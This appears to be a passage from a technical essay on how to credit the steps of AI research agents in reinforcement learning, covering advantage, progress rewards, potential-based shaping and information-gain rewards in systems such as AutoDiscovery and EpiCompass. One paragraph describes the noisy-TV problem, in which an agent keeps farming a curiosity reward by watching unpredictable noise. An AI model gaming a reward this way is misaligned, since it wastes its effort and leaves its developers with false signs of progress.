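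Reinforcement learning has standard terms for these chances. A *state*, s, is the situation in which the agent chooses its next step, and an *action*, a, is the step it chooses. The agent's *policy* is its way of choosing. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the *value* of a state, V(s), is the chance of eventual success when the agent follows its policy from there. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the chance of success when the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. The *advantage* of an action is the difference:

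advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) averages over everything the agent might do next, so a step has a positive advantage if it is better than the agent's average choice in that state.

A step can be correct and still have a negative advantage. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem about a degree-4 polynomial, where two possible next steps are both correct but one is more promising. A step's value also depends on which model finishes the solution, because a strong model may easily work through messy algebra that a weak model would have little chance of completing.

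### Estimating value by finishing the solution many times

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the known answer. The paper estimates this potential by having a model complete the solution eight times from each step. The step's *soft* label is the fraction of completions that reach that answer. Its *hard* label is 1 if at least one completion does and 0 otherwise. Estimates like these, based on repeated random trials, are called Monte Carlo estimates.

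Wang and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) on the hard labels and then used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. Training it instead with a reward model that scores final results raised accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%.

Hard labels are lenient towards dead ends. If a solver has a 30% chance of success after abandoning a line, the probability that at least one of eight endings succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, so the step will nearly always get full marks. But so will many steps that achieved nothing. Soft labels can in principle distinguish useful dead ends from these steps, but eight endings give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is 30%, the typical sampling error is 16 percentage points.

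Estimates of future success may also be weakest early in an inquiry, when they are most needed. That is when an agent usually chooses its first hypothesis, and many outcomes are still possible. Chen and colleagues compared a PRM that judges correctness with a model that predicts success, using a benchmark of solutions with errors. The PRM was better at detecting errors in early steps, and the success model was better in later ones.

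Chen and colleagues then trained one model to judge both whether a step is valid and whether it leads to success, and added the two scores. When it picked from 512 solutions to problems from a Chinese university entrance exam, 50.4% of its picks were right, compared with 47.3% for the PRM. The two scores therefore seem to measure partly different things, at least in mathematics.

### Rewarding progress

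A step can have a high Q because the partial solution was already likely to succeed, even if the step itself was bad. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) give an example with two partial solutions, one with a 0.60 chance of success and the other with 0.30. One possible step lowers the stronger solution's chance to 0.55, and another raises the weaker one's to 0.50. Ranking steps by Q puts the first step ahead, even though it reduced the chance of success. Setlur and colleagues instead reward *progress*, which is how much a step changes the chance of success.

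Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate policy, the *prover*, which finishes the solutions. If the prover were the same as the policy in training, the progress reward would add nothing, because it would push the policy in the same direction as the outcome reward. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds from almost any step and so rates them all as equally good. When they trained a model on a strong prover's Q, its chance of success after each step, the model learned only to rephrase the question. A very weak prover also can't distinguish good steps from bad ones, because it fails from nearly all of them. For search, a good prover was usually the original model given four attempts, with a reward model picking the best.

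The choice of prover would matter for dead ends too, because an expert might recover from almost any of them. A grader who measured progress by the expert's chances of success would hardly distinguish useful dead ends from useless ones.

Setlur and colleagues tested progress rewards on Google's Gemma models. Models trained with both progress and outcome rewards were more than 7 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the outcome reward alone, and they needed about a sixth as many samples to reach a given accuracy. The researchers reject correctness as the main thing to reward, because a model may need to write simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. A step that makes progress can earn credit even if the attempt fails.

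### Separating the decision from the luck

In Setlur and colleagues' setting, the agent's choice determines the next state, which is the old text with the new step added. In an empirical inquiry, the next state also depends on the result of the agent's test, which the agent doesn't choose.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, separate these two influences. Their example is a fair lottery in which two people pick numbers and one of them wins. The winner's choice was no better than the loser's. In the same way, they treat the randomness in an agent's environment as the moves of an imaginary second agent, "nature". If s′ is the state after the result, and there are no rewards along the way and no discount for delay, the change in value has two parts:

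V(s′) − V(s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + [V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

The first bracket is again the advantage, which is the credit for the decision. The second is luck, which averages to zero over the possible results because Q(s, a) is the average of V(s′).

In the river example, suppose success means a report that names the true cause and supports it well enough for the authority to act. The agent's chance of success is 0.40 before the sediment test. It would rise to 0.62 if the test confirmed runoff and fall to 0.30 if the test refuted it, since the agent has no comparable test for the other causes. These invented chances average over the agent's uncertainty about which cause is true. The two results are equally likely, so Q = 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.46.

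| | Runoff confirmed | Runoff refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for the decision to test | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Luck | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Raw change in value | +0.22 | −0.10 |

A reward equal to the raw change would cost the agent 0.10 for choosing a worthwhile test, running it properly and accepting the result.

The luck cancels out over many different rivers, and the raw change averages +0.06. It doesn't cancel out over repeated attempts at the same river, because the true cause never changes. If runoff is not the cause, a perfect test refutes it every time, and every attempt that includes the test loses 0.10. The problem is worse if a developer uses the scores to select steps for a model to imitate, because keeping only steps with positive scores would remove every test that refuted its hypothesis.

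Some experimental evidence supports rewarding the decision rather than its outcome. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trained models to choose questions in a guessing game about animals. One version was rewarded for the information its question actually produced, and the other for the information expected over all possible answers. The version trained on expected information solved 43.3% of the animal games, compared with 34.0% for the other. It also did better on plants and countries, but worse on celebrities (17.3% compared with 23.3%). These rewards measured information rather than the chance of success, but the same distinction between decision and luck applies.

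Rewarding only the decision is harder for the grader, who has to estimate how likely each possible result was and what would have followed from it. A difference as small as the river's 0.06 is also hard to measure. With eight completions before the decision and eight after it, the typical error in the difference would be about 0.25. Reducing that to 0.03 would take more than 500 completions at each point.

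### Going down a line and back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ(s), and adds this reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones and slightly less than 1 if they count for less. The potential can be any function of the state. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the problem, the only other safe change is rescaling the original reward.

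Suppose that the river agent starts from its list of causes, takes up runoff, runs the sediment test and returns to the list. If a state is only a position in this search and γ is 1, the added rewards are

[Φ(runoff) − Φ(list)] + [Φ(test) − Φ(runoff)] + [Φ(list) − Φ(test)] = 0

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the shaping rewards for the trip sum to zero. According to *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019), the method was originally motivated by the need to leave the total reward around a loop unchanged. With γ at 0.99 and Φ(list) at 0.40, the three moves would instead lower the agent's return by about 0.01.

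The zero is misleading here, because the agent returned to the list knowing that runoff was not the cause. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, therefore include the whole history of observations in the state. The list before the test and the list after it then become different states, and the trip earns

Φ(list, with the clean result) − Φ(list, without it)

If the potential is the chance of success, this comes to 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. The trip now gets a nonzero reward for what the agent learned, but the reward is negative because the agent learned that success is less likely.

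Lidayan and colleagues go further and separate information from opportunity. The *value of opportunity* is the agent's best prospects in its present situation under its initial beliefs. The *value of information* compares those prospects with its best prospects in the same situation given what it now knows. In one of their examples, an agent explores a section of a maze and finds no reward. The information still has positive value because the agent can concentrate on the smaller area that remains.

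For example, if a prize is equally likely to be behind any of ten doors and an agent may open five, its chance of finding the prize is 0.50. If the first door is empty, the agent has four openings left for nine doors, and its chance falls to 0.44. With four openings and no information about the ten doors, its chance would have been 0.40. Using up an opening therefore lowered the agent's chance by 0.10, and learning that the door was empty raised it by 0.04.

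Even the value of information can be negative. In another example, a caterpillar on a weed must decide whether to check a neighbouring bush, which has a 10% chance of offering better food. If the caterpillar finds nothing there, its prospects are worse than its initial beliefs implied. The information then has negative value under the definition, even though checking may have been the right decision. Adding the record to the state accounts for what the agent learned, but the reward still depends on luck.

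Potential-based rewards have another limit as a source of partial credit. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the cancellation depends on how the designer treats the final state. If the final potential is zero and there is no discount, the added rewards sum to −Φ(start) in every attempt, whatever the agent did. Any credit for a dead end is then subtracted by the end of the attempt, so it can help the agent learn faster but can't raise the total reward for exploring. If the final potential isn't set to zero, an agent could gain by stopping in a state that only looks promising.

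### What outcome-only training does to dead ends

Training on an outcome reward alone reinforces dead ends in successful attempts and discourages them in failed ones. Chen and colleagues describe a shortcut that labels every step in a model's training data with the verdict on the final answer, so dead ends are again judged by how the attempt ended. The shortcut needs less data than repeated completions, but its estimates are less accurate.

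This treatment isn't biased against good tests. Suppose the algorithm subtracts the average success rate, 0.40, from each result. An attempt that includes the sediment test gets +0.60 when it succeeds, which happens 46% of the time, and −0.40 when it fails. The average is +0.06, which is exactly the credit for the decision to run the test.

The signal is very noisy, though. With these figures, an algorithm would need about 280 rivers before the average reward for the test was two standard errors above zero. With the raw change in value, it would need about 30 if the exact values were known. A developer with few problems, or with problems that take a lot of resources to attempt, may never collect enough attempts to learn that the test was worthwhile.

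Outcome-only training can also reduce exploration. Setlur and colleagues measured how often at least one of N solutions to a problem was right. With 64 or more solutions, the model trained on outcomes alone did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. They suggest that its solutions had become too similar. A model trained on both outcomes and progress rewards didn't have this problem.

Another option is to leave failed attempts out of the reward. In *SocraticPO* (2026), a student model answers a question over several rounds with guidance from a teacher. Each answer is rewarded separately, and only the correct one earns credit. This avoids reinforcing mistakes just because a success followed them. But it gives no credit to a failed answer that exposed a misunderstanding and so helped the teacher correct it.

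### Step rewards based on the known answer

Several methods reward a step according to how much more probable the right answer has become. *CIGPO* (2026), a method for agents that read evidence over several turns, gives each turn *t* before the last the reward

rₜ = log p(y\* | q, e₁, …, eₜ) − log p(y\* | q, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)

where y\* is the right answer, q is the question and e₁ to eₜ are the pieces of evidence so far. A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities, so the reward doesn't drift as training proceeds. *A²TGPO* (2026) uses the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer. *PRInTS* (2025) instead completes each search for information many times and measures how much a step changes the share of right answers.

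These rewards can credit a refutation. Suppose a parasite is the cause and the model's probabilities match those in the river example. The clean result raises the probability of "parasite" from 0.3 to 0.6, so the test earns log 0.6 − log 0.3, or +0.69 with natural logarithms. When nobody knew the cause, the same result had a raw change of −0.10 because it ruled out the easiest route to a good report. A grader that knows the answer can see that the agent has given up a false belief.

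However, the reward can still penalize an agent for bad luck. If runoff is the cause and the assay is the one that misses residues 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of "runoff" from 0.5 to about 0.17. The test then scores −1.10 although the agent did nothing wrong. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound. An agent that sampled upstream of the farms, found nothing and rejected runoff without justification would receive the same +0.69 if a parasite happened to be the cause.

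*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) applies a related reward to reasoning steps. Steps that don't reduce the model's uncertainty about the correct answer get low or negative rewards. This could discourage an agent from raising a reasonable doubt about a hypothesis that later proves true.

The method of Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, is stricter about detours, because its purpose is to shorten solutions. It divides a solution into chunks and records ℓₖ, the average log-probability per token of the right answer after chunk k. The chunk's progress reward is

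Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − highest earlier ℓ)

A chunk gets credit only if it raises the model's confidence in the right answer above its highest earlier level. If a correct solution is longer than the median correct solution to the same problem, the method applies a length penalty, mostly to the chunks with the smallest gains.

Suppose the right answer is "parasite", a single token. Its probability is 0.3 at the start, 0.2 after a chunk that proposes runoff, and 0.6 after a chunk that refutes runoff. The proposal gets a reward of zero and the refutation gets 0.69. If the solution is penalized for being too long, the proposal takes about 82% of the penalty when the setting that controls how unevenly the penalty is split is 1. The method softens this by passing rewards from later chunks back to all earlier ones, so the proposal gets some benefit from the refutation, but a useless remark in the same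 place would get that benefit too.

The progress reward and length penalty apply only to solutions with correct answers. In a failed attempt, the outcome reward discourages every step, including any that made progress.

The method worked well in mathematics. A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote solutions that were 64.3% shorter on average, and its accuracy across five benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model roughly halved the length of its solutions, and its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%. Many of the steps that did not raise confidence were evidently unnecessary. Such steps are less likely to be unnecessary in an empirical report, which is weaker if it names a parasite without ruling out the leading alternative.

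Replacing negative rewards with zero would keep dead ends from being penalized, but it would also over-reward steps that might fail. In the river example, the raw rewards would change from +0.22 and −0.10 to +0.22 and 0. This would raise the average from +0.06 to +0.11, which is more than the test was worth. A pointless gamble with equal chances of gaining or losing 0.20 would earn +0.10 on average, when it should earn nothing.

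### When there is no answer key

All of these measurements require a way to mark the result. Without an answer key, V and Q still make sense as chances of success, but nobody can estimate them by counting correct completions. Luck and the credit for the decision also become unmeasurable, because both are differences between V and Q. An answer-likelihood reward can't be computed, because its formula needs y\*.

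Potential-based shaping can't replace a missing outcome reward. It guarantees that the added rewards won't change which policy is best under the original reward, but an inquiry whose outcome can't be checked has no original outcome reward. If the final potential is zero and there is no discount, the added rewards sum to the same total for every attempt, so they don't favour any attempt over another.

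A substitute would need a definition of success that somebody can apply. It would also have to forecast success before and after each step, and estimate how likely each test result was. A developer could count how often the completions agree, but this measures how settled the agent's opinion is, and an agent that had wrongly rejected runoff might conclude "parasite" every time.

A trained model can provide the forecasts. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained one to estimate h(t), the probability that step t is the first to put a solution in a "wrong state", from which it can no longer reach the right answer. They use the logarithm of the probability that a solution has avoided such a state as a potential, so the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). Scoring a new solution requires no answer key. When the model was used to select one of 32 solutions to each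 of 500 maths problems, 56.6% of the selected solutions were right, compared with 55.2% for the best other method.

Under this definition, a dead end from which the agent can recover is not a wrong state, so the agent need not lose any reward for it. But the reward is never positive, so a test that greatly improved the agent's prospects would get no more reward than a harmless remark. The estimated chance of success can also only fall as the solution goes on, whereas at the river the chance could rise again from 0.30 if the agent found a way to test for parasites. The method still relies partly on an answer key, because Zhang and colleagues trained the model on maths solutions with known answers and labelled steps. Their results don't show that its forecasts would be reliable for the question about the fish, or for any other question without a key.

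### Results that do not fit the objective

Even if a grader predicts perfectly which steps will lead to success, it may be using the wrong definition of success. Bisht and colleagues argue that the aims of a scientific investigation change as it proceeds, so a reward fixed at the start will become outdated. They expect a system with a single objective to discard anomalous results when it should use them to revise the objective. In their example, an agent searches for battery materials and is rewarded when simulations and experiments agree. If a material performs much worse in the laboratory than in the simulation, the agent might drop it, whereas a researcher might use the discrepancy to improve the simulation.

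Similarly, suppose that success in the river investigation means identifying which of the three listed causes is right, and the sediment turns out to contain an industrial chemical that nobody had considered. This result counts as a setback under success-based grading because it lowers the chance of confirming any cause on the list, even though it may be the most important discovery of the investigation.

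This is an argument about what such systems would probably do, and Bisht and colleagues don't test it by training agents under fixed and changing objectives. It is also too strong if it covers every fixed objective, because an agent whose objective is to find the true cause has good reason to follow up the unexpected chemical. A fixed objective can reward an agent for changing its beliefs, but it can't easily reward the agent for changing its question, for example after discovering that the fish had moved to another river and the real puzzle was why.

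One reply to the criticism is that people can assess success later. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years later. An assessment made then would have credited his work, but far too late to train an agent. Even the river authority's five years would be longer than the useful life of most AI models. A grader who knows the outcome may also find it hard to judge the original decision fairly.

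Simulation is a faster proxy. Bisht and colleagues suggest training agents in scientific simulators, such as programs that model the movement of molecules. In a simulated river, a developer could set the true cause, repeat the sediment test thousands of times, and calculate how much credit the decision deserves and how much of the result was luck. But the simulation contains only the causes its designers included, so it can't teach an agent to recognise a chemical that none of them had thought of.

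Proxies can also overstate success. Bisht and colleagues cite GNoME, which searched for new crystals and judged them by their calculated stability. It predicted 2.2 million structures, of which other researchers had independently made 736 by the time of publication. A separate evaluation found that the overwhelming majority of the structures it examined failed on novelty, feasibility of synthesis, or practical usefulness, although many of the structures not yet made may just be untried.

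Bisht and colleagues also propose training models on public peer reviews, especially reviews of research proposals, because those reviewers judge an idea before anyone knows the results. This could provide a measure of success for questions that no simulator covers. But reviewers tend to share the assumptions of their field, and in 1982 they might well have given Shechtman's result a low score.

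## Crediting what a failed test teaches

When the river agent's sediment samples came back clean, the agent learned that runoff was not the cause, but a success-based grader could still record a loss. Information-based grading gives the agent credit for what it learned. It requires only the probabilities before and after the test, not an answer key.

The idea is older than language models. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces it to early work on artificial curiosity, which rewarded agents for observations they had predicted badly. That reward has a well-known flaw, the *noisy TV problem*. Nobody can predict pure noise, so an agent can keep collecting the reward by watching it. At the river, such an agent could spend its whole budget guessing tomorrow's exact fish count. It would always be a little wrong, so it would keep earning the reward without ever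 finding out why the fish left. Later researchers rewarded learning instead of error, for example by estimating how much the agent would learn about its environment from an observation.

### Measuring a refutation in bits

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i, the agent's uncertainty about the cause is its *entropy*:

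H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all the hypotheses are equally likely. With probabilities of 0.5 for runoff, 0.3 for a parasite and 0.2 for a change in the counting method, the entropy is 1.485 bits.

*Realised entropy reduction* is the entropy before a test minus the entropy after it. The *divergence of posterior from prior* (statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities moved. If qᵢ is the posterior of hypothesis i, it is

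D = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ)

This is zero if nothing changed and positive otherwise. *Expected information gain* is the average of either quantity over the possible results, weighted by the probability the agent assigned to each result beforehand. The two averages are always equal, so a test has only one expected gain.

Suppose the agent can also run a perfect test of the counting change, perhaps by recounting the fish with the old method. Testing runoff has an expected gain of 1.00 bit, because the agent thinks the two results are equally likely. Testing the counting change has an expected gain of 0.72 bits, because the agent is already fairly sure of the result.

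Now suppose the tested hypothesis fails. Excluding runoff leaves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with an entropy of 0.971 bits, a reduction of 0.51 bits. Excluding the counting change leaves 0.625 and 0.375, with an entropy of 0.954 bits, a reduction of 0.53 bits. The divergences differ much more. Excluding runoff doubles the probabilities of both surviving hypotheses, which gives a divergence of log₂ 2, or 1.00 bit. Excluding the counting change multiplies the surviving hypotheses' probabilities by only 1.25, which gives 0.32 bits.

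| Priors for runoff, parasite, counting | Result | Expected gain | Entropy reduction | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Runoff confirmed | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Runoff excluded | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Counting change excluded | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | Runoff confirmed | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | Runoff excluded | 0.47 | −0.43 | 3.32 |

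The two realised measures therefore rank the dead ends in opposite orders. Entropy depends on how settled the agent is afterwards, and 0.625 against 0.375 is slightly more settled than 0.6 against 0.4. Divergence depends on how much probability the agent had to move. When a perfect test excludes a hypothesis with prior p, the divergence is −log₂(1 − p), so excluding a more probable hypothesis always produces a larger divergence.

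The disagreement is worse when the agent starts out 90% sure of runoff. Refuting runoff then leaves the other two causes equally likely, and the agent's entropy rises from 0.57 to 1.00 bits. A reward for reducing entropy would penalize the agent for discovering that it was confidently wrong, even though this is the most instructive refutation in the table. The agent would have scored higher with no test result at all. The divergence for the same refutation is 3.32 bits.

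Divergence has a different weakness: it can credit an agent twice for learning nothing. Suppose the laboratory reports residues, which raises the probability of runoff from 0.5 to 0.9, and then withdraws the report as a mix-up, which returns it to 0.5. The divergence is 0.53 bits for the first update and 0.74 for the second, although the agent ends where it began. Entropy reductions would cancel, because over a whole inquiry they add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, regardless of the updates along the way. But this total is highest for an agent that ends up certain, even if it is certain of the wrong cause.

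Expected gain avoids both problems because it depends on the choice of test, not the result, much as the advantage separates the quality of a decision from luck. It is also lower for a poor test. If the assay misses residues 20% of the time when runoff is the cause, the expected gain drops from 1.00 bit to 0.61. If the agent samples upstream of the farms, where the mud will be clean whatever killed the fish, the expected gain is zero.

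Testing the green bridge earns almost no credit under this standard, although a grader that checked only validity would have to accept it. If the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the bridge is the cause, a perfect test has an expected gain of about 0.01 bits. A step that only restates an earlier one has an expected gain of zero, so the standard can also be used to distinguish a promising attempt from a repetition.

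### How AutoDiscovery rewards surprise

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent that has no assigned question. The agent receives a dataset, proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and chooses what to investigate next. It is guided by a reward that depends on *Bayesian surprise*, the divergence between a language model's beliefs before and after the test.

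The system measures a belief by asking the model many times whether the hypothesis is true. It asked GPT-4o 30 times before each test and 30 times after showing it the results. Suppose that the model answers n times in each round, with k "true" answers before the test and k′ after it. The system represents the model's belief by a *Beta distribution*, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and the system starts from Beta(1, 1), whose mean is 0.5. The two rounds then give

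prior = Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

posterior = Beta(1 + k + k′, 1 + (n − k) + (n − k′))

The second line pools the answers from both rounds. A hypothesis earns credit only if the mean crosses 0.5 or lands on it.

Suppose the model gives ten answers before a test and ten after it. If nine of the first ten are "true", the hypothesis has a prior mean of 10/12, or 0.83. If the test refutes it and all ten later answers are "false", the posterior mean is 10/22, or 0.45, and the refutation earns credit. It would still earn credit if one later answer were "true", but not if two were. If only two of the first ten answers are "true", the prior mean is 0.25. Ten later "false" answers lower this to 3/22, or 0.14, and earn nothing because the mean was already below 0.5. Ten later "true" answers would raise the mean to 0.59 and earn credit.

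The credit is 1 for any crossing of the threshold and 0 otherwise, so the size of the divergence does not affect the reward. This makes the rule too coarse for inquiries that work by elimination. If the fish had ten possible causes, each with a probability of 0.1, an agent could correctly exclude nine and identify the tenth without earning any credit for the exclusions. However, the threshold also keeps the agent from earning credit by refuting one green bridge hypothesis after another.

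To choose the next hypothesis, AutoDiscovery uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each hypothesis is a node in a tree, and the model proposes new ones after reading the experiments on the branch above. When a test produces a surprise, the system adds it to the record of every hypothesis on the path back to the root. It then scores each branch as

(surprises in the branch / tests in the branch) + C √(2 ln N / tests in the branch)

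where N is the number of tests under the parent and C controls how strongly the search favours neglected branches. Suppose that C is 1 and a parent has 12 tests below it. A branch with 4 surprises in 10 tests scores 1.10, and a branch with none in 2 tests scores 1.58, so the search tries the neglected branch next. An unexpected refutation thus draws the agent back to the same area, while a run of predictable results gradually sends it elsewhere. A predictable result can also gain from a surprising one further down its branch.

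Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses per dataset. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than four other search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets. When o4-mini replaced GPT-4o, however, it did no better than a greedy search that always followed the highest-scoring branch. More of the surprises were beliefs that the tests overturned than beliefs they newly supported, so the system mostly rewarded dead ends, if an overturned belief counts as one.

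Three raters also judged each of 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets, to compare the model's Bayesian surprise with people's surprise. About 67% of the hypotheses found with Bayesian surprise also surprised the raters. The figure was 11% when the reward came from asking the model directly whether it was surprised, 15% from asking whether the hypothesis was interesting, and 21% from asking whether it was useful.

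The paper calls the raters domain experts, which overstates their expertise. They were workers on the survey platform Prolific who had a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field, and they took a median of about a minute per hypothesis. Some said they were unfamiliar with the data. The result still shows that the model's surprises can also surprise educated people, but it doesn't show that they would surprise a specialist.

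### Surprises that earlier findings had already explained

AutoDiscovery asks the model for its prior belief in each hypothesis without mentioning what the search has already found. In the river example, the system could refute "runoff caused the fall" and then record surprise again when it refuted "pesticide from the northern farms caused the fall". The second test would earn full credit even though it taught almost nothing new.

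In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Before each test, they showed the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results, then asked for its belief again. They counted a surprise when the belief shifted by at least 0.3, whether or not it crossed 0.5. They did three runs of 200 hypotheses on each of five datasets. Runs averaged 85.1 surprises when the model ignored earlier findings and about 32 fewer when it took them into account.

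The paper describes the difference, 37.5%, as the share of surprises that were spurious. This is a net figure, because earlier findings removed 53.5% of the original surprises but also created new ones equal to 16% of the original number. An earlier finding can create a surprise by leading the model to expect the wrong result. For example, if runoff proved harmless in one stretch of the river, residues in the next stretch could be more surprising than before.

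Human experts found the same problem, but less often. Neuroscientists agreed that earlier findings bore on 13 of 44 hypotheses that had surprised the system, and social scientists agreed for 8 of 32. The model may also have overreacted to the evidence it was shown. In a diagnostic test added to *AUTODISCOVERY*, GPT-4o began with a belief of 0.96 that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 statements for the claim and 25 against, its belief dropped to 0.51, as if it had given its earlier belief no weight. Agarwal and colleagues used this result to justify pooling the answers by formula. The follow-up used a different model, GPT-5-mini, but obtained the updated priors by putting the evidence in the prompt, the same method that had failed in this test.

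A better measure of surprise did not by itself improve the search. When the system computed its reward from the updated beliefs, it explored different hypotheses but found almost the same number of surprises that earlier findings could not explain. The reward affected only which branch the search expanded, and the system then picked at random from the hypotheses already on that branch.

Changing that choice helped much more. The revised system skipped hypotheses if earlier findings had shifted the model's belief in them by more than 0.2, removed near-duplicates, and favoured hypotheses unlike those it had tested. It found 30.6% more of these surprises than the original search, or about 41 more in a run of 500 hypotheses. Removing duplicates accounted for much of the gain, since the revised system was only 13.4% ahead of an original search that also removed them. With these changes in place,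 restoring the old reward made little difference.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the revised method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when stronger or conflicting evidence appears. For example, suppose a flood destroyed seven of ten samples and an agent tested the runoff hypothesis with the remaining three. The agent might later skip a proper test because it resembled the earlier one.

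### Credit for opening a new direction

A failed test can also suggest a hypothesis that was not on the list. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, a preprint dated November 2026, give credit for this in a system called EpiCompass. They define *epistemic gain* as the sum of two parts:

total gain = belief gain + exploration gain

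Belief gain is progress in judging the hypotheses the agent already has, which can mean lowering a probability as well as raising one. Exploration gain is progress in seeing where to look next, for example by noticing an observation that no current hypothesis explains. EpiCompass uses a language model to judge both parts qualitatively and, despite the formula, does not compute either in bits.

EpiCompass keeps a tree of hypotheses. For each one, it records a probability and marks every experiment as supporting it, conflicting with it or neutral. After a new experiment, the model revises the probabilities, and the agent receives a summary that includes open directions, which are experiments no hypothesis explains, inputs the agent has hardly varied, and pairs of hypotheses no experiment has yet distinguished.

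When the agent proposes a hypothesis, the model generates four candidates and selects one. It is instructed to prefer a candidate that fits the evidence and opens a promising direction, and not to pick the one it judges to be true. Before submitting an answer, the agent receives the whole tree and may run more experiments or change its answer. In the river example, the unexpected industrial chemical would appear among the open directions.

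Yu and colleagues tested EpiCompass on three benchmarks in which an agent runs experiments to recover a hidden law. NewtonBench uses altered laws of physics, ActiveSciBench-Chem uses enzyme reaction rates, and DiscoverPhysics uses particles in simulated worlds. With the model Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, EpiCompass recovered 60.9% of the laws in NewtonBench. A plain agent that alternated reasoning and action recovered 46.6%, and the best rival, which tried to falsify each hypothesis before submitting it, recovered 53.7%. EpiCompass also had the best main score on every benchmark when run with two other models. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, its laws for DiscoverPhysics predicted motion far better than the plain agent's, but its written explanations scored lower, at 0.506 against 0.539.

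The researchers then removed the components one after another, so each row of the table lacks everything that the rows above it lack.

| Version of EpiCompass | NewtonBench, laws recovered | ActiveSciBench-Chem, accuracy | DiscoverPhysics, prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.9% | 79.0% | 1.42 |
| No belief updates | 57.7% | 67.9% | 1.39 |
| Also no final check | 54.6% | 64.2% | 4.32 |
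| Also no choice among candidates by epistemic gain | 47.8% | 64.2% | 25.46 |

The last row tests the credit most directly. Choosing candidates by epistemic gain added nearly 7 points on NewtonBench and nothing on the chemistry benchmark, and it greatly reduced the error in DiscoverPhysics. Part of the benefit may come from generating four candidates instead of one. A rival method that also generated four, but picked the one that seemed most promising, recovered 49.9% of the NewtonBench laws. EpiCompass without belief updates or a final check recovered 54.6%, so its selection criterion, together with the record of evidence behind it, probably helped too.

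EpiCompass did more to help agents give up failed hypotheses than to broaden their search. On NewtonBench, the share of attempts in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. The share in which it explored too narrowly fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%.

AutoDiscovery and EpiCompass use the credit they assign to steer a search, not to train a model. Amayuelas and colleagues note that AutoDiscovery's results stay in the search tree rather than in an updated model, and Yu and colleagues state that their method does not alter the model's parameters. In a search, a generous reward for refutations can at worst waste part of that search, but in training it would change how the agent behaves on every later question. The best evidence about training still comes from the guessing games described earlier, which mostly favoured rewarding the expected gain.

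### Causes that are not on the list

The calculations in bits assume that one of the listed hypotheses is true. If the real cause is an industrial chemical that nobody thought of, the refutation of runoff is still correct and still earns its 1.00 bit, but it also makes the agent more confident in two false hypotheses.

The agent could reserve some probability for "something else". If it reserved 0.1, a result that proved the cause was not on the list would earn log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If it reserved nothing, no result could raise that probability above zero. But "something else" makes no definite predictions, so the agent would have to guess how likely a clean sediment test would be if the cause were something nobody has described. It needs that likelihood to calculate the test's expected gain.

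AutoDiscovery avoids the problem by judging each hypothesis separately as true or false, which covers every possibility. The drawback is that refuting runoff does not automatically raise the probability of a parasite. EpiCompass makes the probabilities of its retained hypotheses add up to 1, so it can assign a high probability to the best of a bad set. Its list of unexplained experiments is a useful safeguard, since an observation that conflicts with every hypothesis stays on the list however the probabilities are divided.

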